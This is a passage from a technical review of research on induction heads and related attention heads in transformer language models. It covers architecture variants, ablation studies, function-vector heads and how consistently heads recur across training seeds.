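All the models so far use ordinary attention or close variants of it, but some recent designs change how keys and values are made. In multi-head latent attention, introduced by DeepSeek, each layer compresses the residual stream at every position into a short vector. All the heads in the layer then compute their values and most of each key from this vector, while a small separate part of the key carries position. The model needs to store only the compressed vectors while it generates text, which saves a lot of memory.

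S, Sojitra and Chauhan (2026), in *Through the Bottleneck*, trained a model of this kind with 114 million parameters, 24 layers and 192 heads. They detected five induction heads, all in layer 12. The three strongest previous-token heads were in earlier layers (2, 3 and 10), which fits the usual two-step circuit. The paper suggests that the induction heads gather in one layer because the keys and values there come from the same compressed vector, so it is efficient for all the heads to use it.

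These five heads score only 0.194 to 0.250, so the model would have no induction heads by the 0.3 threshold used in the other surveys. But S and colleagues measured attention on short passages from TinyStories, a collection of simple children's stories, instead of random tokens. In such passages "the" often recurs with a different noun after it, so even a strong induction head is unlikely to attend to every earlier continuation. The low scores may therefore be due more to the test than to the heads. Stories also don't guard against false positives as random tokens do.

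The evidence that compression gathers the heads into one layer is even weaker. S and colleagues trained one model from one random seed and had no standard model of the same size, trained on the same data, to compare it with, and they list both points as limitations. The result suggests that induction-like attention survives when keys and values pass through a narrow bottleneck. It would take several more training runs to find out whether the bottleneck affects where the heads form.

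### A model with a built-in way to copy

Godey and Artzi made a more informative change, and they did have matched standard models. They added a component to the output of a transformer that can copy tokens directly from the text. At each position $t$, it compares the model's final vector with the final vectors at the current and earlier positions and produces weights $\alpha_t(\tau)$ that add up to one, much as an attention head does. The weights then count as votes for the tokens at those positions:

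$$p_{\text{copy}}(v) = \sum_{\tau \le t,\; x_\tau = v} \alpha_t(\tau)$$

The final prediction mixes this with the ordinary one,

$$p(v) = (1 - \lambda_t)\, p_{\text{LM}}(v) + \lambda_t\, p_{\text{copy}}(v)$$

where the model itself sets $\lambda_t$, the weight on copying, at every position. After "The Durs", the component can put its weight on the earlier "leys", which makes "leys" likely without any attention head having to raise its logit. Nobody tells the model when to copy. It learns this from the usual task of predicting the next token.

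Standard models with 1.7 billion parameters had 13 to 15 induction heads on the 128-token test, while those with the copying component had 4. Induction was usually concentrated in a single head with a very high score. The models with the copying component nevertheless copied better. With full attention, or a mix of full and short-range attention layers, they predicted the repeated half almost perfectly at every length tested, including lengths where the standard models failed.

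The obvious interpretation is that a network develops many induction heads when it has no simpler way to copy. Copying is useful in almost any text, since about 60% of the tokens in the training data had appeared earlier in the same 4,000-token context. In a standard transformer, attention heads have to do the copying, and the result must pass through the output matrix, whose input vector is far shorter than the vocabulary. Godey and Artzi argue that this last step also hinders learning. In a smaller, 135-million-parameter model, over 99% of the training signal, measured by gradient size, was lost on its way back through the output matrix. The copying component preserved up to 85% of the signal at early positions.

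The same difference appears in an artificial task where each sequence repeats one symbol, so the model only has to copy it. With a vocabulary of 512,000 symbols, the standard model reached 34% accuracy, while the model with the copying component solved the task at every vocabulary size tried. But the component did not improve models that read text as single bytes, which have a vocabulary of only 257 entries. These experiments measured how well the models learn, and Godey and Artzi did not repeat the count of induction heads in them, so the link between the easier training signal and the smaller number of heads is plausible but untested.

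The component replaces only part of the induction circuit. To choose the earlier "leys", it needs information that "urs" came before it, which the layers below still have to supply. Previous-token heads therefore probably remain, although the study does not count them. Olsson and colleagues' smeared keys did the reverse, supplying the preceding token but not the copying. In both cases, training adapted to what the architecture already provided. This suggests that induction heads recur because ordinary transformers share a frequent problem and a limited set of mechanisms for solving it, and that a fairly small change to those mechanisms can reduce the number of heads by about two-thirds.

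### Speech models that start from text models

Researchers have also found induction heads in models that process speech. In *In-Context Learning in Speech Language Models*, Pouw, Mohebbi and colleagues (2026) studied SpiritLM, which predicts the next token in mixed sequences of speech and text. It represents speech as discrete tokens that each cover about 25 milliseconds of sound. The researchers gave it one or more examples of a written sentence followed by a recording, then had it read sentences aloud.

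The 50 heads that scored highest on speech tokens and the 50 that scored highest on text tokens had half their members in common. Two random groups of 50 from the model's 1,024 heads would share only two or three. Many heads therefore apply the same matching rule to sounds and to words, while others specialise. Removing either high-scoring group sharply reduced the model's ability to learn the task from the examples, while removing 50 random heads had little effect.

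But SpiritLM began as Llama-2-7B, a text model, which its developers then trained further on speech and text together. It probably inherited many of its induction heads from Llama and adapted some of them to the new tokens. When Pouw and colleagues ran the random-token test on both models, scores were generally higher in the original Llama, so the extra training may have weakened the heads. They present this comparison as preliminary.

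*Induction Head Origins of SLAM-ASR Speech Recognition Models* (Fedorchenko and Alumäe, 2026) studies speech recognisers that connect an existing speech encoder, which turns audio into vectors, to an existing text model. Training changes only a small network between the two that converts the encoder's output into vectors the text model can read. Because the text model's weights do not change, any induction head in the recogniser is a head inherited from the original text model.

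The text model receives the converted audio and then writes the transcript one token at a time, so the audio serves as the earlier occurrence of each word. After the model writes a word, an induction head matches it with that word's vectors in the audio and attends to the vectors that follow, which represent the next word. The match is approximate because the converted audio need not equal the vector for any written token.

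Fedorchenko and Alumäe tested whether recognition depends on this by ranking the heads of three text models on repeated random tokens and stopping the top ten in each from attending to the audio. The table gives the resulting word error rates and their range over three training runs of the connecting network.

| Text model | Intact | Top ten induction heads blocked | Ten random heads from the same layers blocked |
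|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2-3B | 3.3–3.6% | 7.1–8.3% | 3.3–3.6% |
| Gemma 2-2B | 3.8–4.0% | 23.2–53.5% | 4.0–4.2% |
| Ministral 3-3B | 3.0–3.4% | 3.9–5.5% | 3.1–3.4% |

The effect is much larger in Gemma, partly because ten heads are about 5% of its total, compared with 1.5% in Llama and 1.2% in Ministral. But in all three models, heads selected with random text tokens mattered for transcribing speech. This is good evidence that the random-token test identifies heads with a general function, and it extends the evidence to Mistral's Ministral.

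Neither study shows that induction heads developed independently in a speech model. The heads in SpiritLM probably come from Llama 2, and those in the recognisers belong to their text models. Showing that training on speech alone produces induction heads would require a model trained on speech from random initial weights.

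## What happens when the heads are removed

Researchers use ablation to test whether heads with similar induction scores serve the same function in different models. They remove a head's contribution while the model runs and measure what gets worse. Saldaña Ulloa removed single heads from eight small models, with mixed results. Removing groups of heads has larger effects, but these depend heavily on the task.

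### Three ways to remove a head

A head adds a vector to the residual stream at every position, and zero ablation replaces this vector with zeros. This method is simple but can remove more than intended. If a head adds the same large vector everywhere plus a small part that depends on the text, later layers adapt to the constant part during training. Deleting it can then do damage unrelated to induction.

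Mean ablation replaces a head's output vector with its average over some reference text. This keeps the constant part of the output and removes the part that depends on the current text. The choice of reference text matters, because an average over few-shot prompts, for example, still contains whatever those prompts have in common.

Both methods also change where later heads attend. If an experimenter removes the previous-token head in the Dursley example, the induction head can no longer attend to "leys" correctly, so the measured damage includes the induction head's failure too. Olsson and colleagues avoided this with pattern-preserving ablation. They ran the model once and recorded all the attention weights, then ran it again with one head's output set to zero and the recorded weights held fixed, so the induction head still attended to "leys". This method is good at identifying the heads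 that copy, but it misses the contribution of heads that help later heads attend to the right position.

Removing almost any heads, by any method, can make a model worse, and the damage depends on how many are removed and from which layers. Researchers therefore need to compare removing induction heads with removing the same number of random heads from the same layers. They should repeat the comparison with several random selections, since a single selection may include an unusual head.

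### The ablations of 2022

Olsson and colleagues ran more than 50,000 ablations, all in their small models. In the attention-only models, almost all of the in-context gain (the drop in loss from the 50th to the 500th token) appeared to come from induction heads. They considered this strong causal evidence. The only other source of the gain they could think of in a two-layer attention-only model was plain copying heads, but one-layer models also have those and don't develop much of a gain.

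*In-context Learning and Induction Heads* rates the evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in small models with MLPs as strong, but the evidence that they account for most of it as only medium. For large models, the paper relies mainly on correlations, yet its thesis is that induction heads, including those that match and copy similar things rather than identical tokens, might be responsible for most in-context learning in these models.

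They acknowledged that larger models have room for more kinds of mechanism, so above some size, other heads might together contribute more than induction heads.

### Few-shot tasks in larger models

Crosbie and Shutova tested larger models in 2024, but measured few-shot accuracy instead of loss. They used mean ablation to remove the 1% or 3% of heads with the highest prefix-matching scores from Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B. One percent is about 10 heads in Llama and 23 in InternLM2. As a control, they removed random heads from the same layers.

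Some of the tasks were artificial. In one, the model saw labelled sequences of four letters and had to label a new sequence. The label was "Foo" if the sequence alternated between two letters, as in "X H X H", and "Bar" if the letters were random. In another, a fruit followed by an animal was "Foo", and a piece of furniture followed by a profession was "Bar". The table gives accuracy with ten examples in the prompt. Guessing would score about 50%.

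| Task and model | Intact | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Letters, Llama | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
| Letters, InternLM2 | 88.1% | 73.4% | 86.9% | 72.5% | 84.1% |
| Word pairs, Llama | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |
| Word pairs, InternLM2 | 95.6% | 90.0% | 94.6% | 89.1% | 96.3% |

Removing 1% of heads reduced performance most on the letter task in Llama, by 31.6 percentage points. Removing the same share did less damage in InternLM2, and performance fell much less on the word pairs than on the letters.

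Crosbie and Shutova also tested ordinary classification tasks, measuring how much more accurate the models were with ten examples than with none. Removing induction heads equal to 1% of Llama's total eliminated this improvement on a sentiment task. On a task about whether sentences are subjective, it cut the improvement by 64%, while removing random heads cut it by 12%. On hate speech detection, there was no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

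To check that the heads were using induction, the researchers left them in place but stopped them from attending to tokens that had followed something similar to the current token. On the letter task, blocking this attention in 1% of Llama's heads reduced accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as low as when the heads were removed. In InternLM2, blocking it in 3% of heads reduced accuracy to 61.2%, compared with 72.5% when the heads were removed, perhaps because a head that has to attend elsewhere adds misleading information.

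This is good evidence that the induction pattern matters for these tasks. However, the labels "Foo" and "Bar" both appear in the examples, so a model can succeed by finding a similar example and copying its label. That would not be enough for a task such as translation.

### Function-vector heads

A model given the prompt "sea: mer, bread: pain, dog:" must infer that the task is translation into French. A function-vector head carries a compact representation of the task shown by such examples. If researchers extract this representation and add it to the model's computation on a prompt without examples, the model still tends to perform the task.

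Yin and Steinhardt (2025), in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?*, compared these heads with induction heads in 12 models. They used seven Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, four GPT-2 models and Llama-2-7B. They identified induction heads by prefix matching on repeated random tokens. For function-vector heads, they used a method by Todd and others that starts by shuffling the answers among the examples, so that the prompt no longer shows the task. The experimenter then replaces a head's output with its average output on correct prompts for the same task. If $y$ is the right answer, the head's score is

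$$S_h = p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt, head } h \text{ replaced}) - p(y \mid \text{shuffled prompt})$$

averaged over many prompts and tasks. If the replacement raises the probability of "chien" from 0.05 to 0.20, for example, the head scores 0.15 on that prompt.

Yin and Steinhardt defined induction heads as the top 2% of heads by induction score, and function-vector heads as the top 2% by function-vector score. In seven of the 12 models, no head belonged to both groups, and in the others the overlap was 5% to 15%. Function-vector heads were usually in slightly later layers than induction heads. The two scores were related, however. In most of the models, a typical function-vector head had a higher induction score than about 90% to 95% of all heads, and a typical induction head ranked similarly high by function-vector score.

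Removing many high-scoring induction heads is therefore likely to remove some function-vector heads as well. To limit this, Yin and Steinhardt skipped the top 2% of function-vector heads when they removed induction heads, and skipped the top 2% of induction heads when they removed function-vector heads. They used mean ablation on 1% to 20% of heads and tested the models on 19 tasks, with ten examples in each prompt. They had not used most of these tasks to find the function-vector heads.

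Without this protection, removing either kind of head lowered few-shot accuracy more than removing random heads did, and removing function-vector heads lowered it the most. With the protection, removing induction heads from models above one billion parameters had about as little effect as removing random heads, while removing function-vector heads still lowered accuracy substantially. The two kinds had similar effects in the 70-million-parameter model, and the gap widened as models got larger. Zero ablation and replacing a head's output with another head's led to the same conclusion.

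The comparison slightly favours function-vector heads, because their score already measures how much a head helps a model answer few-shot tasks correctly, while the induction score measures only where a head attends in meaningless text. Testing on new tasks reduces this advantage but doesn't eliminate it.

Function-vector heads also have mixed effects. *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations* (2026) searched three Pythia models for heads sensitive to the labels in the examples. Some of these heads supported the right answer and others suppressed it, so the effect of removing them all depends on the balance between the two groups.

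### A change during training

In the Pythia models, Yin and Steinhardt found that induction heads appeared around step 1,000 of 143,000 (roughly 2 billion tokens) and function-vector heads around step 16,000 (roughly 34 billion tokens). Both timings are approximate because the study examined only eight checkpoints. Few-shot accuracy began to rise around when the induction heads appeared and kept improving gradually.

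The heads that drive few-shot learning may therefore change during training. Induction heads could account for the early improvement, since strong function-vector heads do not yet exist. But this is an inference from scores on saved checkpoints. The removal tests used only finished models, so they do not show which heads a model relied on earlier in training, such as at step 5,000.

Many heads that became function-vector heads had high induction scores early in training, which fell as their function-vector scores rose. No head made the opposite change. Yin and Steinhardt suggest that induction may be a stepping stone to the more complex function-vector mechanism. They also consider that these heads may perform both functions, and that their induction scores fall because their attention is divided. This would not easily explain why removing function-vector heads with low induction scores does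 so much damage.

### How far the dispute is about measurement

In models above 345 million parameters, Yin and Steinhardt found that removing induction heads reduced the in-context gain more than removing function-vector heads did, the reverse of their result for few-shot accuracy. The difference shrank as model size increased. Below 160 million parameters, removing either kind reduced the gain little more than removing random heads did.

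Much of the disagreement with the 2022 paper therefore comes from the use of two different measures of in-context learning. On the measure Olsson and colleagues used, the in-context gain, induction heads still matter more than function-vector heads in most of these models. The newer results undermine the inference from that gain to in-context learning in general, and particularly to the few-shot abilities that made the subject interesting to most people.

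Protecting function-vector heads from removal also affects the result. The 2022 thesis allowed for induction heads that also do more abstract things. A head that scores high on both measures would support that thesis, but Yin and Steinhardt's procedure leaves it in place when testing induction heads. This can't explain the whole result, because in the seven models where the groups did not overlap, the protection makes no difference until the experimenter removes more than 2% of heads.

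The newer results are harder to reconcile with those of Crosbie and Shutova, since both studies measured few-shot accuracy. Yin and Steinhardt suspect that earlier studies credited induction heads with effects that came from heads of both kinds. They may be right, but Crosbie and Shutova also found large effects when they blocked only the induction pattern. Crosbie and Shutova used different models from Yin and Steinhardt, and tasks that can be solved by copying a label. Nobody has yet repeated their experiment on Llama-3-8B with the function-vector heads left intact.

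### Models that get no reward for copying

Removing heads from a finished model cannot show whether the model needed them to develop its abilities. *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying* (Şahin, Feucht and colleagues, 2025) studied this by training models with little incentive to copy. Whenever a pair of tokens reappeared in a text, the loss omitted the pair's second token. For example, when "Durs" and "leys" appear together again, the model still sees the second "leys" but is not trained to predict it. The rule excluded 31.7% of the 41.7 billion training tokens from the loss.

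They trained a one-billion-parameter model in this way and an ordinary one for comparison, both with Pythia's design and settings. At step 5,000, the ordinary model continued repeated random sequences correctly 93.7% of the time, compared with 13.3% for the altered model. A third model, trained with the same number of tokens excluded at random, reached 93.5%. The loss of copying was therefore due to which tokens they excluded rather than how many. By the end of training, the altered model had recovered some of this ability, but its accuracy was still 66% lower than the ordinary model's.

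The altered model had only one head with a prefix-matching score above 0.8, while the ordinary model had 12. High-scoring heads did not always copy. Six of the altered model's ten highest-scoring heads made the correct token less likely, compared with two in the ordinary model.

Şahin and colleagues then tested both models on 34 few-shot tasks that call for new answers, such as naming a country's capital, with five examples in each prompt. The altered model did about as well as the ordinary one, averaging 19.5% accuracy against 20.6%. Some of these tasks have only a few possible answers, so the right one may appear in the examples by chance. When the researchers removed such cases, the altered model did better, at 22.1% against 15.1%.

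The difference was especially large in three tasks that involve classifying or judging whole sentences. The ordinary model's accuracy fell from 39.2% to 4.7% when the right answer appeared in none of the examples. Few-shot accuracy can therefore also include a good deal of copying, so it separates copying from learning a task less cleanly than the dispute over measures might suggest.

The experiment also helps explain what the in-context gain measures. The gain rose suddenly in the ordinary model, as usual, but got worse during training in the altered one. When Şahin and colleagues used only texts in which neither the 50th nor the 500th token could be copied from an earlier pair, the sudden rise disappeared from the ordinary model, and the two models no longer differed significantly. The sharp change that Olsson and colleagues saw early in training was probably mostly due to models learning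 to copy.

Function-vector heads still developed in the altered model, and its few-shot performance still depended on them. This counts against the idea that a model has to develop many strong induction heads first. But the altered model still had some prefix matching, and a few weak induction heads might be enough to help function-vector heads develop. The researchers report similar results at 2.8 billion parameters. Accuracy was low in all these models, so more demanding forms of few-shot learning may develop differently.

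### Removing heads from copying itself

Induction heads should matter most when the task is just copying. Xu (2026), in *Spectral Probe-Circuits*, tested this in three models that use about one billion parameters per token, though one of them, OLMoE, has seven billion in total. Each 256-token test text contained a random pair A B once, then filler, then A again. Xu set the outputs of the most selective induction heads to zero and measured how often the model's top prediction was B.

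| Model | Heads removed | Intact | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 1B | 3 | 4.05% | 0.25% | 4.40% |
| OLMo 1B | 3 | 1.00% | 0.05% | 2.20% |
| OLMoE | 4 | 4.80% | 0.00% | 1.30% |

Removing three or four heads nearly eliminated the ability in every model, but the intact models were already very poor at the task. OLMo gave 20 correct answers in 2,000 texts (1%) when intact and one after the heads were removed. The control was weak in OLMoE, where removing random heads from the same layers produced most of the drop.

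The models also differed in how many heads the ability depended on. Two heads were enough to account for it in OLMo, but in Pythia 1B, Xu had to remove 11 before accuracy fell to zero.

When Xu removed random sets of 11 heads from the same layers of Pythia 1B, the results varied widely. One selection raised accuracy from 4% to 36%, while eight further selections gave an average of 8%, with a range from 0.65% to 28.3%. Xu could not find a consistent explanation. With this much variation, a single random control could have been misleading. The result for the induction heads still holds, because removing the 11 induction heads gave a lower accuracy than any random selection.

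Removing eight or nine previous-token heads also reduced accuracy to between 0% and 0.3% in the three models, which fits the two-step circuit. However, the paper lists identical control figures for these heads and the induction heads, although a matched control would have to remove more heads here, and from different layers. It is therefore uncertain whether the drop is specific to removing previous-token heads.

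*Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning* (Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues, 2026) applied a test from research on human memory to Llama-3.1-8B, Mistral-7B, Qwen2.5-7B and Gemma-2-9B. Each prompt listed 500 common words in random order and then repeated one from the middle. A model that relied on induction would predict the word that had followed it in the list. The table shows the average probability of that word in the instruction-tuned version of each model.

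| Model | 1 induction head removed | 100 induction heads removed |
|---|---|---|
| Mistral | 4.30% | 1.42% |
| Qwen | 0.42% | 0.02% |
| Gemma | 0.35% | 0.16% |
| Llama | 0.07% | 0.06% |

Choosing evenly among the 500 words would give each a probability of 0.2%. Removing induction heads greatly reduced the preference for the next word in three families, while Llama had almost no such preference to begin with. Removing random heads usually raised that word's probability, as it did in some of Xu's controls. Bajaj and colleagues suggest that some other heads may work against copying.

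In a second test, the prompt contained several lists of 14 letters, each followed by a copy, and the model had to copy a new list. Removing induction heads impaired Llama and Qwen more than removing random heads did. Llama thus depends on these heads when the prompt makes clear that it should copy, although a single repeated word barely affects it. The other two models did not learn the task reliably enough to test.

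The researchers report an average induction score of 0.34 over the heads of the base Llama-3.1-8B, but Crosbie and Shutova found that only about 3% of heads in the closely related Llama-3-8B scored 0.3 or more. The two studies almost certainly measured different things, so the 100 removed heads may include many that Crosbie and Shutova would not count as induction heads.

Even for copying, the heads that score highest may be only part of the mechanism. *The Communication Map of a Transformer* (2026) uses a model's weights to find groups of heads that communicate with one another. Mean ablation of the five known induction heads removed only 60.8% of the model's advantage on repeated random tokens. Other heads in their group had almost no effect individually but served as backups.

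### Present without being needed

Strengthening a model's induction heads does not necessarily make it rely on those heads more if it also has backup heads. Sabry and Belz (2025), in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, tested this with models of 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters. They trained some models on natural text alone and others on natural text mixed with sequences of 20 random tokens followed by the same tokens in either the original or reverse order. These sequences were most common at the start of training and gradually disappeared. All models of a given size received the same amount of computation, so the added sequences replaced some natural text.

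The repeated sequences reliably increased induction activity but did not consistently improve few-shot performance. On 14 standard tests, the best of the altered models was within 0.3 percentage points of the natural-text model at every size. At one billion parameters, the natural-text model did best on simpler tasks, such as capitalising a word or choosing an item from a list.

Sabry and Belz then removed the top 2% of induction heads in each layer. This hurt few-shot performance more than removing random heads, and the relative loss was largest in the models trained only on natural text. So the models with more induction activity depended less on their strongest heads, probably because they spread the same function over more heads. Sabry and Belz argue that making a mechanism more visible does not make the model's performance depend on it.

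*How Depth Growth and Looping Shape In-Context Learning in Language Models* compares three models of about 3 billion parameters, all trained on the same 100 billion tokens in the same order. One is a standard transformer with 36 layers. The grown model expands from four layers to 36 during training. The looped model has 28 distinct layers but runs a block of eight of them twice, so each token goes through 36 layer steps.

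The grown and looped models gained more from context than the standard model. Both were worse at predicting the first tokens of a text but improved more as the text went on. With eight worked examples in the prompt, the grown model solved about 7 percentage points more school mathematics problems than the standard one, but the looped model's lead had almost disappeared. In separate experiments, small networks classified handwritten characters by either using examples in their context or memorising fixed labels. Grown and looped networks kept using the examples longer and memorised less than a standard network of the same depth.

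The removal tests followed Yin and Steinhardt's procedure, which protects one kind of head while removing the other, and reproduced their main result. In all three models, removing function-vector heads hurt few-shot performance more than removing induction heads did, and the reverse held for the in-context gain. But when the researchers removed larger shares of induction heads, both measures fell further in the grown and looped models than in the standard one.

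With 9% of heads removed, the damage from losing function-vector heads soon levelled off, while the damage from losing induction heads kept growing at later token positions. In the grown and looped models, induction heads eventually became more important than function-vector heads for predicting late tokens, but in the standard model function-vector heads remained more important throughout.

The grown model also had stronger induction heads than the standard model by the end of training, so its greater dependence on them is not surprising. The looped model's top 2% of heads had an average prefix-matching score close to the standard model's, but removing its induction heads hurt it more. Prefix-matching scores alone would not have shown this difference.

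## Models retrained from different random seeds

Pythia and Llama differ in many ways, including their data, tokeniser and training settings. Retraining one architecture from a new random seed removes most of these differences. The seed determines the random choices in training, usually the network's initial weights and the order of the training text. Trott treats this as the easiest case for any claim that findings carry over between models. If a mechanism does not recur here, there is little reason to expect it in a different family.

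Heads are numbered arbitrarily within a layer, so researchers have to match them across networks by function. They can run the same test on every head and see which ones pass, or take a head in one network and find the head in the other with the most similar attention pattern.

### The same time but different heads

The most direct evidence on induction heads comes from just three runs in *What Survives the Reset*, which used a Llama-style model with 127 million parameters and 12 layers of 12 heads. The runs differed only in their initial embeddings, data order and tokeniser. Each layer started with the same weights in all three runs, so head numbers are comparable across them.

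Even when training finished, no two models shared an induction head. Across the three runs, twelve different heads scored above 0.3 for prefix matching, an average of four per run. The previous-token heads were little more consistent, with ten heads above the threshold of 0.5 and none that passed in all three runs. Two random sets of four heads out of 144 would share only about 0.1 heads on average, so random placement would also produce almost no overlap.

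The researchers repeated the test with networks already trained on something else. They kept the trained layers, replaced the embeddings and output matrix, and trained each network three times on English. In the table, overlap is the number of induction heads two runs share, divided by the number found in at least one of them, averaged over pairs of runs.

| Earlier training | Different induction heads across three runs | Present in all three | Overlap |
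|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12 | 0 | 0.00 |
| Artificial language of nested and crossing brackets | 19 | 0 | 0.03 |
| Sequences of part-of-speech tags | 5 | 4 | 0.87 |
| English | 4 | 3 | 0.83 |

Training on English or on part-of-speech tags had already produced induction heads, and later training kept them in the same positions. Training on the bracket language had produced no induction heads. It did leave one previous-token head, part of the first half of the circuit, that all three later runs kept, but the induction heads in those runs still formed in different positions.

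This comparison is between individual heads, not layers, so the heads could still have formed at a similar depth in each run. They probably were not all in one layer, because if each of the three runs had picked four of that layer's 12 heads at random, there would have been no overlap only about once in 3,500 tries. But they could easily have been spread over a few neighbouring layers.

Timing varies much less between seeds, both in these models and in the three-seed check in *Predicting the Emergence of Induction Heads in Language Model Pretraining*.

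### Previous-token heads in Pythia

*PolyPythias* does not measure induction heads, but its models could be used to test this on more runs, since each new run has its own initial weights and its own ordering of the training text. The paper notes that the models' answers begin to improve around step 1,000, and connects this to induction heads by citing Olsson and colleagues and Tigges and colleagues. It leaves when circuits form in each seed to future work.

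Trott studied previous-token heads, which form the first half of the induction circuit, in 36 of these runs, scoring every head on ten English stories. In every run, strong previous-token attention appeared around step 1,000, or roughly 2 billion tokens. The strongest head's score over training correlated on average at 0.99 between seeds of the same model size and 0.95 between sizes.

These correlations make the agreement look more precise than it is. Trott examined 16 checkpoints, 12 of them at or before step 1,000. Any two curves that stay flat until step 512 and then rise steeply will correlate strongly, even if one rises several hundred steps before the other. Larger models tended to develop the heads slightly earlier, and Chen and colleagues' retrained Pythia models suggest the same for induction heads.

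The new runs were trained on the text in different orders and still developed previous-token heads at about the same time. This is further evidence that no single repetitive stretch of text triggered the change in every Pythia model. But every seed used the same learning-rate schedule and batch size, so those settings could still determine the timing.

The heads' positions varied more. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, the strongest previous-token heads formed in layer 3 in some seeds and layer 4 in others. Across model sizes, the heads tended only weakly towards the middle layers. An induction head must be in a later layer than the head that supplies its keys, so a previous-token head in layer 4 leaves only layers 5 and 6 for the induction heads that depend on it.

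The finding about position is less secure than the one about timing. When Trott divided each head's attention to the previous token by its attention to the current one, the timing results stayed much the same but the position results did not. Trott also measured only where the heads attend, not what they output.

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, looked for heads that help a model work out the meaning of an ambiguous noun, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb", and found a similar split. They checked all 154 checkpoints from each of nine training runs of the 14-million-parameter Pythia model. In every run, attention from the noun to the preceding word rose most sharply between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended most to that word was in layer 3 in about half the runs and layer 4 in the rest.

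This evidence is only partly independent. The informative word came immediately before the noun, so an ordinary previous-token head would pass the test. One of the two main heads in the original Pythia-14M was close to being a previous-token head. When Rivière and Trott changed the phrase to "friendly sort of lamb", that head mostly attended to "of".

### Three circuits for one task

In two-layer models, the depth of these heads can't vary much between seeds, because the previous-token head has to be in the first layer and the induction head in the second. *Embryology of a Language Model* (2025) reports a consistent pattern across the heads of a two-layer model in all four seeds. In a three-layer model, the two heads can be placed in more than one combination of layers.

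*Invariant Learning Dynamics of Transformers in Inductive Reasoning Tasks* (2026) studies how the initial weights determine which of several competing induction circuits wins in an attention-only transformer with three layers and one head in each. The researchers designed the task so that only an induction circuit could solve it. Such a circuit needs two heads in different layers, and the network has three such pairs, which matches the number of competing circuits in the paper. After training, the researchers built three reduced versions of each network, each keeping the weights for one circuit, and counted the circuit whose version had the lowest loss as the winner. They did this for several thousand seeds.

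All three are induction circuits, so a researcher could not distinguish them by the network's answers alone. This helps explain how timing can recur more consistently than position. The training data favor the same computation in every run, but several sets of heads can perform it equally well, and small initial differences can determine which set learns it first.

### Matching every head in 1,210 models

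In *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability*, Bali, Stanley and colleagues (2026) compared all the heads in the network rather than counting only those that pass a test. They trained 24 configurations of GPT-style models 50 times each, varying the number of layers (2, 4 or 8), the number of heads per layer (8 or 16), the presence of MLPs and the optimiser. They also trained two versions of the 12-layer GPT-2 small five times each.

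To measure how reliably a head recurs, they chose one model as a reference and followed four steps:

1. Run a prompt through the reference model and a second model, and compare the head's attention weights with those of a head in the same layer of the second model. The measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical patterns and 0 for patterns with no overlap.
2. Average this similarity over 100 prompts.
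3. Repeat for every head in that layer of the second model, and keep the highest average.
4. Average these best matches over all the other models with the same configuration.

If $A_h^m(p)$ is the attention pattern of head $h$ in model $m$ on prompt $p$, the stability of the head is

$$S_h = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{n \neq m}\;\max_{h'}\;\frac{1}{100}\sum_{p}\cos\!\left(A_h^m(p),\,A_{h'}^n(p)\right)$$

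where $N$ is the number of trained models and $h'$ runs over the heads in the same layer of model $n$.

In a model with eight layers, eight heads per layer and MLPs, average stability fell from close to 1.0 in layer 1 to about 0.70 in layer 5, then rose again towards the end of the network. The dip was deeper in models with more layers. In the 8- and 12-layer models, the least stable layer was between 40% and 80% of the way through. The result seems relevant to induction heads because the strongest ones in fully trained models often occur in the earlier part of that range.

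The dip might occur because similar heads form in different layers from one run to the next, while the procedure matches heads only within a layer. Bali and colleagues tested this by allowing matches from any layer. Scores rose slightly, but the dip remained. The best match for most heads was still at a similar depth, though matches for middle-layer heads were spread across more neighbouring layers.

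The scores are also hard to interpret on their own. Heads in the early and late layers are more similar to others in their layer than middle-layer heads are. It is easy to find a good match in another model for a head from a layer of similar heads, even if nothing specific to that head has recurred. Several heads can also share a best match, so the procedure does not test whether two models have the same number of heads of a given kind.

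Bali and colleagues found that stability fell sharply as prompts grew from 5 to 50 tokens, and attributed this to more varied interactions between tokens. Part of the fall may be arithmetic, because the first token can attend only to itself and so all heads agree there. A pure previous-token head and a head that attends only to the first token also agree at the second position. Their similarity is therefore 2/5 (0.4) on a five-token prompt but 2/50 (0.04) on a 50-token prompt, although neither head has changed its behaviour.

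Bali and colleagues compared Adam, a standard optimiser, with AdamW, which adds weight decay by shrinking the weights slightly at every step. Weight decay made heads more stable in the deeper models with MLPs and in all the attention-only models, with almost no effect on how well the models predicted text. Layers with larger query weights tended to be less stable, which may be why limiting the weights helps. However, the Llama-style models in *What Survives the Reset* also used AdamW, and their induction heads had no positions in common, so weight decay does not ensure that individual heads form in the same place.

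Bali and colleagues do not single out induction heads, so their results bear on these heads only indirectly. Their prompts were 100 short, varied openings of stories, letters, recipes and other texts, written by a language model. Where nothing in the text repeats, an induction head often attends to the first token, as many other heads do. Its best match in another model could therefore be a head that *always* attends to the first token, and the score would be high even if the second model had no induction head. Other heads in the middle layers could cause a dip in the scores there, so such a dip does not show that induction heads fail to recur. Running the same procedure on repeated random tokens would be a much better test of whether induction heads recur, and Bali and colleagues have released the weights of all the models.

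### Heads that change roles during training

The head that performs a function can also change within a single training run. In Pythia-160M, Tigges and colleagues tracked name-mover heads, which copy the right name in the John and Mary sentences. One of them, head 6 of layer 4, began doing this after about 4 billion tokens and suddenly stopped at about 30 billion. They saw a similar change among successor heads, which raise the probability of the next item in a series, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". The main successor head, in layer 5, lost this behaviour late in training, as a head in layer 11 was gaining it.

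Neither example is an induction head, but induction heads are part of the same circuit for the John and Mary task. They supply information to a middle group of heads, which steer the name movers away from the repeated name. To test whether this arrangement lasted, Tigges and colleagues disrupted the connections at each step of the circuit and compared the damage with that from disrupting everything that could affect the same step. Once the circuit had formed, the connections they had identified generally accounted for more than half of the effect for the rest of training, and the shares changed little when individual heads changed roles.

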